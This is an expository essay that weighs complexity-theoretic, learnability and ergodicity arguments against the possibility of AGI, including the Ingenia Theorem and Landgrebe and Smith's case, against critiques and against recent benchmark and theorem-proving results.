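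The limit K on program length affects what the theorem shows about real systems. An odd-or-even rule over n features takes about n bits to write down, one for each feature to mark it as in or out. So on Hirahara's instances the problem is hard only if K is below roughly n bits, which means the whole program must be shorter than the description of a single situation. If Dr. Ingenia were allowed a slightly longer program, she would soon have an almost perfect predictor.

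Real developers are nowhere near this limit. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹² bits. That is about 30,000 times the size of a million-word description of a situation in plain text.

Allowing long programs doesn't make learning easy in general. Hirahara notes that learning can still be proved hard under cryptographic assumptions, roughly that secure codes exist, though whether it is NP-hard was still an open question. So whatever the length limit, there are very probably sources of data that no fast method can learn from. The theorem's relevance to AGI depends on whether human behaviour is one of these sources.

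### Guerzhoy's refutation

Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof does not address this. His *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a 2024 preprint published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, traces the error to the symbol D. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. Step 1 assumes that M can learn human behaviour, but step 2 gives M something else to learn, such as Hirahara's encrypted bits. If M fails on those, no contradiction follows, because step 1 did not assume that M could break codes.

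Defining AI-by-Learning as the task of learning from every such distribution repairs the proof, but the name no longer fits the task. The theorem is then that for every fast learning method there is some distribution on which it fails. Computer scientists have known this in outline since Leslie Valiant founded the theory of learnability in 1984. An argument against AGI needs to show that every fast method fails on the human distribution in particular.

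Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would lead to false conclusions about other tasks. The proof uses no facts about people, so one can replace "human behaviour" throughout with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show, and conclude that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would equally apply to the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

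He compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT instance hard because SAT is NP-hard. If every condition in the instance mentions at most two guests, it belongs to a special case called 2-SAT, which a computer can always solve quickly. Showing that an instance is hard therefore requires examining the instance itself.

This also undermines the reasoning from Dr. Ingenia's advantages. Perfect data and a low bar make her task easier than a real developer's, but it is much harder in another respect, because she has to cope with every distribution that a computer can sample from, while a real developer only has to cope with the human one. The difficulty of her task therefore puts no lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

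The objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AGI. The nearest thing to a defence that Guerzhoy discusses is the suggestion that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, because it must be quick to sample. That restriction excludes very little, since Hirahara's locked shares are quick to sample, and so is a distribution over random gibberish.

### Inductive bias and the No Free Lunch theorems

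Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, nearly all the chess moves people make are legal, so anyone modelling those moves can largely rule out illegal ones. Natural images also have regularities that random pixels lack. A learning system benefits from such structure if its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions over others, suits that structure.

The No Free Lunch theorems show why every learner needs a bias. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe a situation, which makes eight possible situations, and a learner has seen the right answer in seven of them. Two rules fit those seven answers, one giving "yes" for the eighth situation and the other "no". If every rule is equally likely, no method can do better than guessing. Averaged over all possible rules, all learners, including people, perform equally badly on cases they have not seen.

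But nobody has to learn a rule drawn at random from all possible rules. Convolutional neural networks, which succeeded on ImageNet, apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. This builds in the assumption that an edge or an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Such an assumption, called an inductive bias, works very well for photographs but is useless for encrypted data. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find a good inductive bias for AGI. A proof of intractability would have to show that none exists, or that nobody can find one in a reasonable time.

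*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes learning problems in which slightly more examples make learning much faster. This is another reason not to infer the difficulty of one learning problem from that of a similar one. It doesn't refute the Ingenia Theorem, since Dr. Ingenia can already draw as many samples as she has time for.

Showing that learning problems are hard on average, not just in the worst case, would not be enough either. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, by Hirahara and Nanashima, proves that a version of the short-program problem is hard to approximate on average if and only if NP is hard on average. Average-case hardness is stronger than the kind the Ingenia Theorem uses, but hardness averaged over many problems does not establish whether a particular problem with its own structure is hard.

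### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour precisely enough to reduce a hard problem to learning it, and nobody has such a description. One could instead try to show that human behaviour is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy would find that result highly interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues don't offer it.

A more promising idea is to look for something unlearnable within human behaviour. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work out the rule from examples. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short, random-looking string. If people can carry out any algorithm, then perhaps some of what they do is as hard to learn as a hash function.

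Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory, so they write down their intermediate steps. The problem may become easy if the data include those steps, and unnatural if they don't. No human could predict the messages of a person who encrypts them with a secret list of random numbers, so an AI's failure to do so doesn't show that it falls short of human intelligence. It is also possible that people use only algorithms already published as code. A model trained on the code for a hash function doesn't need to infer the function from examples of its output.

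### What the theorem predicts about existing systems

Van Rooij and colleagues apply their result to existing AI systems. They write that these systems "fail to meet the low standard" of the theorem and behave wrongly in exponentially many situations. They expect rigorous tests to always reveal the difference between these systems and humans, so in their view anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough.

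The low standard is to beat chance. In pre-training, the situation is a stretch of text, and the behaviour is the next word that a person wrote. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a random guess is right once in 50,000 attempts. Even the language models of 2019 did far better than that on text they had not seen. No finite test can contradict the theorem, because it concerns what happens as situations grow without limit. For the same reason, it cannot be used to predict how any particular system will perform or the result of any test that someone could run.

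They also argue that developers can't build a mind piece by piece. If modeling language, reasoning and perception separately and then joining them were tractable, modeling the whole mind would be too, which the theorem rules out. This argument assumes the theorem is about human minds, so it fails for the same reason.

One conclusion in "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" still holds. The paper objects to claims that AGI is inevitable, because anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a method that is guaranteed to work. Nobody has one for AGI, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. But people often succeed in searches without a guarantee, as drug companies do when they find new medicines, so AGI could still be likely.

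### The 2026 restatement

Van Rooij and Guest restated the result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* that warns psychologists against replacing human participants with AI. They take it as proved that training a human-level AI is intractable, and write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". The article doesn't mention Guerzhoy's objection.

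The forecast about the sun goes beyond the theorem even on their own reading of it. NP-hardness describes how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows with problem size, not how many years a problem of a given size would take. The article's wording became more cautious before publication. The preprint said that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way. The published version says "cannot realistically" and adds that the claim concerns behaviour across all domains. Van Rooij was less cautious in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University news item about the article, where she said that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

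### Other sceptical arguments, sorted by type

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts the best-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit each would need. He assigns several to more than one type and often has to interpret arguments that their proponents stated informally.

| Type of limit | What the argument claims about human-level language | An example |
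|---|---|---|
| Computability | No algorithm can produce it | The argument from Gödel's theorem |
| Complexity | An algorithm exists but would take too long to run | Jerry Fodor on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which beliefs a new event affects |
| Learnability | A fast algorithm exists, but models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia Theorem |
| Representation capacity | Language models couldn't contain the algorithm, whatever their parameters | The comparison of models to "stochastic parrots" that stitch word sequences together |
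| Category error | Human language is not a computational process at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller on meaning, which they say no model can learn from text alone |

Many of the arguments are about learnability, even if they sound broader. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how the world works. A large enough network could represent one, so Guerzhoy thinks the real question is whether a network can learn it from text.

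Experiments can test such claims, and at least one claim has already failed. In 2020 Bender and Koller gave the language model GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals", and it answered wrongly. They argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind, could do simple sums that year.

### Evolution as a counterexample

Guerzhoy applies the argument from the brain to intractability. A physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second option is not quite absurd, because only a planet where it happened would have observers. Guerzhoy still thinks it is more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an improbable event. A simpler response is to drop the assumption that producing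 intelligence is intractable, since nobody has proved it.

Evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't show that Dr. Ingenia's method would work. Children, who are closer to her situation, learn to talk and behave like the people around them from far fewer words than a language model reads. That would be impossible if human behaviour were as hard to learn as a code. Evolution gave children an inductive bias, and whatever part of it is in the genome fits into less than a gigabyte. So a bias that makes human behaviour learnable exists and isn't enormous, but how much work engineers would need to find one is unknown.

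### Limits on a single pass through a transformer

Some results about representation capacity do have proofs. Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network that sends its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question, and then outputs one token (a word or part of a word).

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that circuits of a fixed depth can simulate a single pass through a transformer that stores its numbers with limited precision. If a standard conjecture about these circuits is correct, no such transformer can track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles in one pass. The task is simple, but its steps must be done in order, and a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of steps in sequence.

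*Hallucination Stations* (2025), by Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, makes a related argument based on how much calculation a language model does. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it produces. If every method of answering a question takes at least 10¹⁵ operations, the model can't work out the answer in one pass and can only guess it or recall it. Sikka and Sikka conclude that language models can't reliably carry out tasks above a certain complexity, or check whether someone else has done them correctly.

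Both limits are less restrictive when a model writes out intermediate steps, because it reads each step back in before producing the next. It can note where the cups are after every shuffle, for example. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer allowed to write a polynomial number of steps can in principle solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the numerical example, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is enough if the model uses them well. Sikka and Sikka reply that the number of reasoning tokens is still far too small for many tasks. For those tasks, a model can write a program and run it on a separate computer, where the number of operations depends on how long the computer runs.

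## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI depends on the lack of mathematical models of human intelligence, so faster computers would not weaken it. Landgrebe is a biochemist and physician who runs an AI software company, and Smith is a philosopher.

They began with a narrower claim. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that mathematics cannot model how people behave in a dialogue, that an AGI would have to behave that way, and that there can therefore be no AGI. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extends this from dialogue to the whole brain and body, and their October 2026 paper defends the book against its critics. In premises:

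1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human brain and body.
2. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
4. To build an AGI, engineers would need an adequate model of the system behind human intelligence.
5. So nobody can build an AGI.

"Complex" is a technical term here for the opposite of a "logic system", whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that the book attributes to complex systems. Their parts and boundaries change over time, the parts are of many kinds and interact in different ways, and all four basic physical forces usually act in them. A steady supply of energy keeps such a system from settling down, its surroundings affect what it can do, and tiny initial differences can grow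 into large ones. The remaining feature is non-ergodicity, which Landgrebe and Smith put at the formal core of their case.

### Ergodicity and Peters's gamble

A process is ergodic for some quantity if the average of that quantity over one long run equals its average across all possible runs. Throwing a die is ergodic because one die thrown a million times averages about 3.5, and so do a million dice thrown once each. Now suppose that half the coins in a bag have two heads and the other half have two tails, and somebody draws one coin and tosses it forever. This process is non-ergodic because any single run gives either all heads or all tails, while the average across all possible runs is 50 percent heads.

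Landgrebe and Smith take their own example from Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*. A player bets on a fair coin, round after round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected growth factor per round is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

which looks like a gain of 5 percent a round. But over a long run a player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is therefore

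√0.9 ≈ 0.949

or a loss of about 5 percent. After two rounds, a player who started with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, each equally likely. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, while the median player has 52 cents and only about 14 percent of players are ahead. A few enormous fortunes keep the average up.

The gamble is a good example of non-ergodicity but a poor example of something mathematics can't model, since two numbers and a fair coin describe it completely. A program could estimate these from a few hundred rounds and work out the gamble's other properties. Peters deals with the non-ergodicity by switching from wealth to its growth rate, the change in the logarithm of wealth per round. This rate is ergodic and averages about −0.05, whether one averages over time or across many players. The bag of coins is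 even easier to model, because one toss reveals all the later ones. Tossing an ordinary fair coin is ergodic, yet nobody can predict the next toss, so ergodicity and predictability are separate properties.

Landgrebe and Smith partly anticipate this objection. They warn that real complex systems lack the gamble's regularity. That may be true, but then the difficulty must come from other features of those systems, and the gamble is no evidence for it.

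### The step to machine learning

A supervised learning system looks for a function f that makes few errors on its training examples. If there are n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ, and ℓ measures how wrong an answer is, the system tries to make this average small:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Developers care about a system's average error in use, but training measures its average error on the training examples. Statistical theory connects the two averages by assuming that the training examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for human intelligence. They say people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so a system in use will meet cases that its training distribution did not cover, and a low error in training does not guarantee a low error in use.

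Saba's (2022) sympathetic review of the book, also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, uses self-driving cars to illustrate the problem. Once many of them are on the road, their collective behaviour may change the rules of driving, so data from before they arrived could not describe the traffic they will face.

Such changes do happen, but non-ergodicity doesn't cause them. In the example of the bag, the process is non-ergodic although the mixture of coins never changes. And when a hospital buys a new scanner, the distribution of its images changes whether or not the process that produced the old images was ergodic. In *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (2022), Hanneke studied learners that make a prediction, see the right answer and then update. He proved that one such learner will in the long run do at least as well, on average, as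 any fixed rule, provided only that the inputs are stationary, meaning that their statistics stay the same over time. Earlier proofs had also required ergodicity, which Hanneke showed was unnecessary. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, though, and the learner may still predict badly if every fixed rule does.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a system will fail, either. Learning theorists have worked out how much a guarantee weakens as conditions change. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues as one of the cornerstones of the field. In simplified notation:

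error in new conditions ≤ error in training conditions + ½d + β

Here d measures how far apart the two distributions of inputs are, on a scale from 0 to 2, and β is the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves across both conditions. If d is 0.1 and β is 1 percent, a model with a 2 percent error rate in the training conditions will have an error rate of at most 8 percent in the new ones. If d is 0.6, the limit rises to 33 percent. For large d the bound guarantees nothing, although the model may still do well. A large β is a more serious problem, because then no single rule works well in both conditions, and training in the first alone is not enough to do well in the second.

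So the bound supports the conclusion that the guarantee weakens as new conditions become less like the old ones, which falls short of impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with word sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any twenty-word sentence a user types is absent from it, and language models answer such sentences all the time. They also declared in their book that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network whose replies would suit a conversation as a whole. In July 2023 Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably gives such replies, though he doesn't think it understands them.

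### Universal approximation

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to a theorem that George Cybenko proved in 1989 and that Kurt Hornik and colleagues independently proved in a similar form. According to the theorem, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, some network with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. Roughly, a few units together can produce a bump over a small part of the region, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate the function. The defenders conclude that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, a large enough network can produce it.

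Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem only establishes that a suitable network exists, and that training might never find it. They are right, so the theorem does not prove that AGI is achievable.

They also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, while the real world is open and keeps changing. This objection is weaker. Every text or image that a computer can receive has a maximum size, so the possible inputs are bounded even if the world is not. And a changing world doesn't require a changing function if the input includes information about what has changed. For example, an election may change the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?", but it doesn't change the right answer when the input is that question together with a particular day's newspaper.

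Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks can represent what they need to. The theorem therefore does little to settle the dispute, which is about what a network can learn.

### Simulating a brain

The other theoretical objection is the argument from the brain, with the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle as its extra premise. The universal machine that Deutsch had in mind was a quantum computer, because an ordinary Turing machine does not meet his strict standard for quantum systems. Quantum mechanics describes how the state of an isolated system changes over a time t with the formula

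U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the system's energies and interactions, and ħ is a constant of nature. A universal quantum computer could calculate this as accurately as anyone liked, so in principle it could do whatever a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith call the principle a conjecture, which is fair, but that supports their argument less than it would support Penrose's, because they don't claim that the brain's physics is uncomputable.

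Their main reply is that a simulation would need the Hamiltonian and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. It would also have to include the brain's surroundings, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They are surely right that this is impractical. Storing a single byte per particle would take 100 trillion terabytes, and a full quantum state needs vastly more. But this is an objection only to copying a particular brain atom by atom, which is not how AI companies work. It also leaves them with a weaker claim, because if the brain's dynamics are computable, then a program with human intelligence exists, and they can argue only that nobody can obtain one by measurement or training. To rule out training, they rely on the argument about changing distributions.

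They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and so could not forecast an open environment. This reply fails because people can't forecast an open environment either, and each person has only one life history. An exact simulation with a camera and a microphone would react to new events as the original person would. It would therefore qualify as AGI under any definition that takes human ability as its standard.

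### Does AGI require a model of the brain?

Rapaport attacks premise 4 hardest. The book maintains that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, and that this requires a model that predicts the system's behaviour. Rapaport answers that emulation could at most be one way to do it. He compares the argument to saying that people can only reach the moon by ladder and that no ladder is long enough, which overlooks rockets.

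Rapaport also thinks the book expects too much of models. It calls inexact predictions "insufficient" for machines that replace people in complex tasks, and it requires self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. Every model leaves things out, and Rapaport argues that it has to. A hot-air balloon pilot needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas, and would only be distracted by a list of where all its atoms are.

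Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that perfection plays any part in their argument. In their view, nobody can model a complex system well enough at any level of exactness, and that includes a parrot that immediately masters a new situation while foraging. This defends premise 2, but it gives no reason to think that building a machine that handles new situations requires first modelling the parrot.

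Simon makes a related distinction between copying one particular thing and making another thing of the same kind. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a simulated hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Someone who hopes to live on as a computer program may need an accurate copy of their own brain, but an AGI only has to be intelligent.

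Rapaport argues that the impossibility in premise 2 is only practical, because the book cites the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility but offers no comparable proof of its own. The book accepts that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but relies on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue that the revolution required here will never come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Saba raises the same doubt, remarking that "never" is a very long time, but finds the book's case against known mathematics very convincing.

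### Aircraft, systems that keep learning, and people

Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in the 1970s, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." The Wright brothers had no model of a bird's muscles or nerves. The air around a wing is often turbulent, and turbulence is one of the book's own examples of a complex system that equations can't predict in detail. Engineers manage with approximations, wind tunnels and safety margins. So building something with a natural ability doesn't always require a model of the natural system that has it.

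The comparison is weak in one respect, because aircraft designers had a fairly good theory of lift and nobody has an equally good theory of intelligence. But people can build things whose behaviour they can't predict. Saba gives the example of a program that rewrites itself while it runs. A trained neural network is a more familiar example. It counts as a logic system because equations define it completely, yet it evidently acquires abilities that nobody wrote into it.

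Systems that keep learning after deployment are a harder case for Landgrebe and Smith, whose formal argument compares a fixed training distribution with whatever comes later. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) dropped the usual assumption that all data come from one unchanging distribution. He compared learners that stop after training with learners that keep adjusting to new cases, even without being told the right answers. A learner succeeds if its average error eventually approaches zero, whatever the true rule is. Hanneke constructed a learner that keeps adjusting and succeeds on every stream of data on which any such learner could. He also proved that no learner that stops after training can do the same.

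This partly supports Landgrebe and Smith, because a system that stops learning is at a disadvantage in a changing world, but the remedy is to let it keep learning. Hanneke's theorem allows the inputs to change but requires the true rule to stay the same, and a good long-run average can still include rare disasters. He also proved that no statistical test can reliably tell from the data whether learning is possible on a given stream. Neither optimists nor their opponents can therefore establish by observation whether the world is learnable, and optimists have to assume that it is.

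The parameters of today's language models mostly stay fixed between releases. A model can still read about an event that happened after its training and take it into account, and its developers can train it further.

The argument's biggest weakness is that people face the same changing world. Someone who grew up before smartphones later had to deal with conditions that their early "training" did not include. If this ruled out general intelligence, people would not have it either. Landgrebe and Smith exaggerate when they say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". People have a long childhood, years of schooling and a brain that evolution has shaped, and even so a driver who has never seen snow may well skid off the road.

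Simon argues that people hardly cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes unaided, and that their best tools for coping with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If coping with the help of imperfect models counts, computers may be able to cope too, but if it doesn't, people can't cope either.

Landgrebe and Smith could argue that brains succeed because they are complex systems. Simon considers this and points out that a neural network in training seems to share several of the seven features. Its parameters change, it can get stuck in a poor solution that depends on the path its training took, and small differences can lead to different results. A hurricane has these features too, so they are clearly not enough for intelligence by themselves. Whether they contribute to it in brains or in networks is an open question.

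### Generalising to new conditions

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) wrote in *Why machines do not understand* that machines can at best partially emulate the mind, just as a forecast partially emulates the weather. Weather forecasting is therefore a fair test of how much a partial model can do. In recent years, AI models that learn from past weather have begun to compete with simulations based on the laws of physics.

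*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned models on 178 tropical cyclones from years outside each model's training period. Cyclones are a hard test because they are rare, occupying about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations. In 2025 a learned model called FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the leading European physics-based system for about 90 percent of the 41 storms compared. Its advantage was larger around cyclones than over the whole globe. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the physics-based system predicted more accurately.

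In a harsher test, researchers also removed the strongest cyclones from a model's training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that the model then could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most violent kind. According to the paper, an ordinary test would have missed this because dividing the data at random can put similarly extreme storms in both the training set and the test set. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar complaint about AI companies' benchmarks, and on this they have a point, because a good score under familiar conditions is weak evidence of performance under unfamiliar ones.

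The failure on Category 5 storms is an example of the difficulty they describe. Yet the weather has every feature that is supposed to make mathematical modelling impossible, and learned models forecast the paths of new storms better than physicists' simulations do. How well these models generalise depends on how far a new storm lies outside their training data and whether the patterns they learned still hold there.

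## What AI results to date show about the claimed limits

A single successful test can refute the claim that no machine will ever do a particular thing, but it doesn't show that other abilities will follow. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

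Tests of AI systems can't disprove most of the theorems behind the impossibility arguments, but they can provide evidence for or against the predictions that sceptics attach to those theorems. Two such predictions are that machines will fail on anything absent from their training data and that a program can't arrive at a new concept.

### Why a high score can mislead

Sceptics answer that many of the successes are partly illusory because benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) overstate what models can do. Their best example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and passes if its repair satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidates and removed the defective ones. Developers then began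 routinely reporting scores on it when they launched models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The most common flaw was that the tests required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case the tests look for a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for extra repairs that nobody had asked for.

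These flaws make models look worse than they are. The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the audited problems, all of which o3 found hard. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

OpenAI also found contamination, which inflates scores. The projects and their repairs are public, so they end up in models' training data. When OpenAI had one model question others about the problems, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced parts of the description and the official repair word for word. GPT-5.2 had passed 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it apparently recalled from the project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the description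 left out. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Landgrebe and Smith cite the audit as part of a wider argument about contamination. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit contamination, leading models scored about 23 percent at its release, while comparable models scored above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. They concede that the new problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. They also cite an experiment in which researchers hid one wrong answer from each multiple-choice question. Some commercial models could guess the missing text, which very likely means they had seen the questions before.

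They add that a measure stops being good when people aim at it, which is known as Goodhart's law. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Doing this raises the published score even if no version is better than another. If ten equally good versions get ratings that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

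All this supports Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion that such scores can't establish general intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. In a footnote, they themselves call language models very effective at programming when people carefully review the output. Settling whether models have the ability requires tasks whose answers can't have been in the training data.

### Games with no instructions

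ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes close to that. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Ordinary members of the public can solve every game, but the leading AI models scored under 1 percent at launch.

By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 percent, but the score depends on the setup, meaning the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two setups. The standard one is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long.

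| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did far better on the adapted setup with no reasoning effort than on the standard one with the maximum. It also criticizes a widely shared comparison, 99.9 percent against 7.8 for an older OpenAI model, for mixing the two setups. Both points are fair, but the adapted setup lets the model remember its recent reasoning, as every human player can, without giving it any information about the game. OpenAI had earlier tripled the older model's score by changing two settings, one of which kept the model's reasoning from step to step.

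In November a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on the adapted one, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also calls a special test setup.

Memorised answers are a poor explanation for these scores. ARC Prize publishes some games for practice but holds back the ones it uses for official results. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the same precaution for the older ARC tests, which use static puzzles. A company could in principle still see the tasks when its servers run the model. ARC Prize's public competition prevents this because entrants submit programs that run without internet access. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2, the older puzzle test, scored 91.25 percent on the private tasks, up from 24.03 percent the year before. The winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 percent.

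Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. ARC Prize's *Results* show that some recent models do well on the puzzles but badly on the games. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Perhaps only the strongest models have the ability the games require, or perhaps their developers trained them on games of this type. Even a model trained that way has to discover the rules of each new game. GPT-6 Astra did so by keeping notes, in its own shorthand, on where each object was, how the objects affected one another and which moves to make next. Those notes are hard to reconcile with the view that language models have no internal picture of how a world works.

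GPT-6 Astra's result also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about material absent from training. They expect tests built from withheld and constantly renewed material to confirm it, but GPT-6 Astra passed a very similar test a month before their paper appeared. They could reply that the games in that test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize agrees that the games differ from life in this way and says that a perfect score is not proof of AGI.

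### Theorems that nobody had proved

Open problems in mathematics are an even better test for memorisation, because no training data can contain a proof that nobody has found. Proofs can also be written as code in the programming language Lean, where a program called a proof checker accepts them only if every step follows from the ones before.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, posed in the late 2000s, concerns formulas whose variables are switches, each 0 or 1, and whose value always stays between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this example:

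f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a switch is the squared change in f from flipping it, averaged over all settings. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is on, so its influence is 0.02. If v is the variance of f and d is the largest number of switches multiplied together, the conjecture says that some switch always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many switches there are. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

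A research system built by the startup PSI, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it. Four specialists who had proved a special case in August then read the proof and wrote an exposition of it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he had not yet understood the proof himself, but believes it because Lean certified it and those specialists understood it. He also thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some more years.

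The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge offered no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

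The people who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts in number theory had vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, not an easier one that resembles it. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. For two of those checkers, there is also a proof, relying on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

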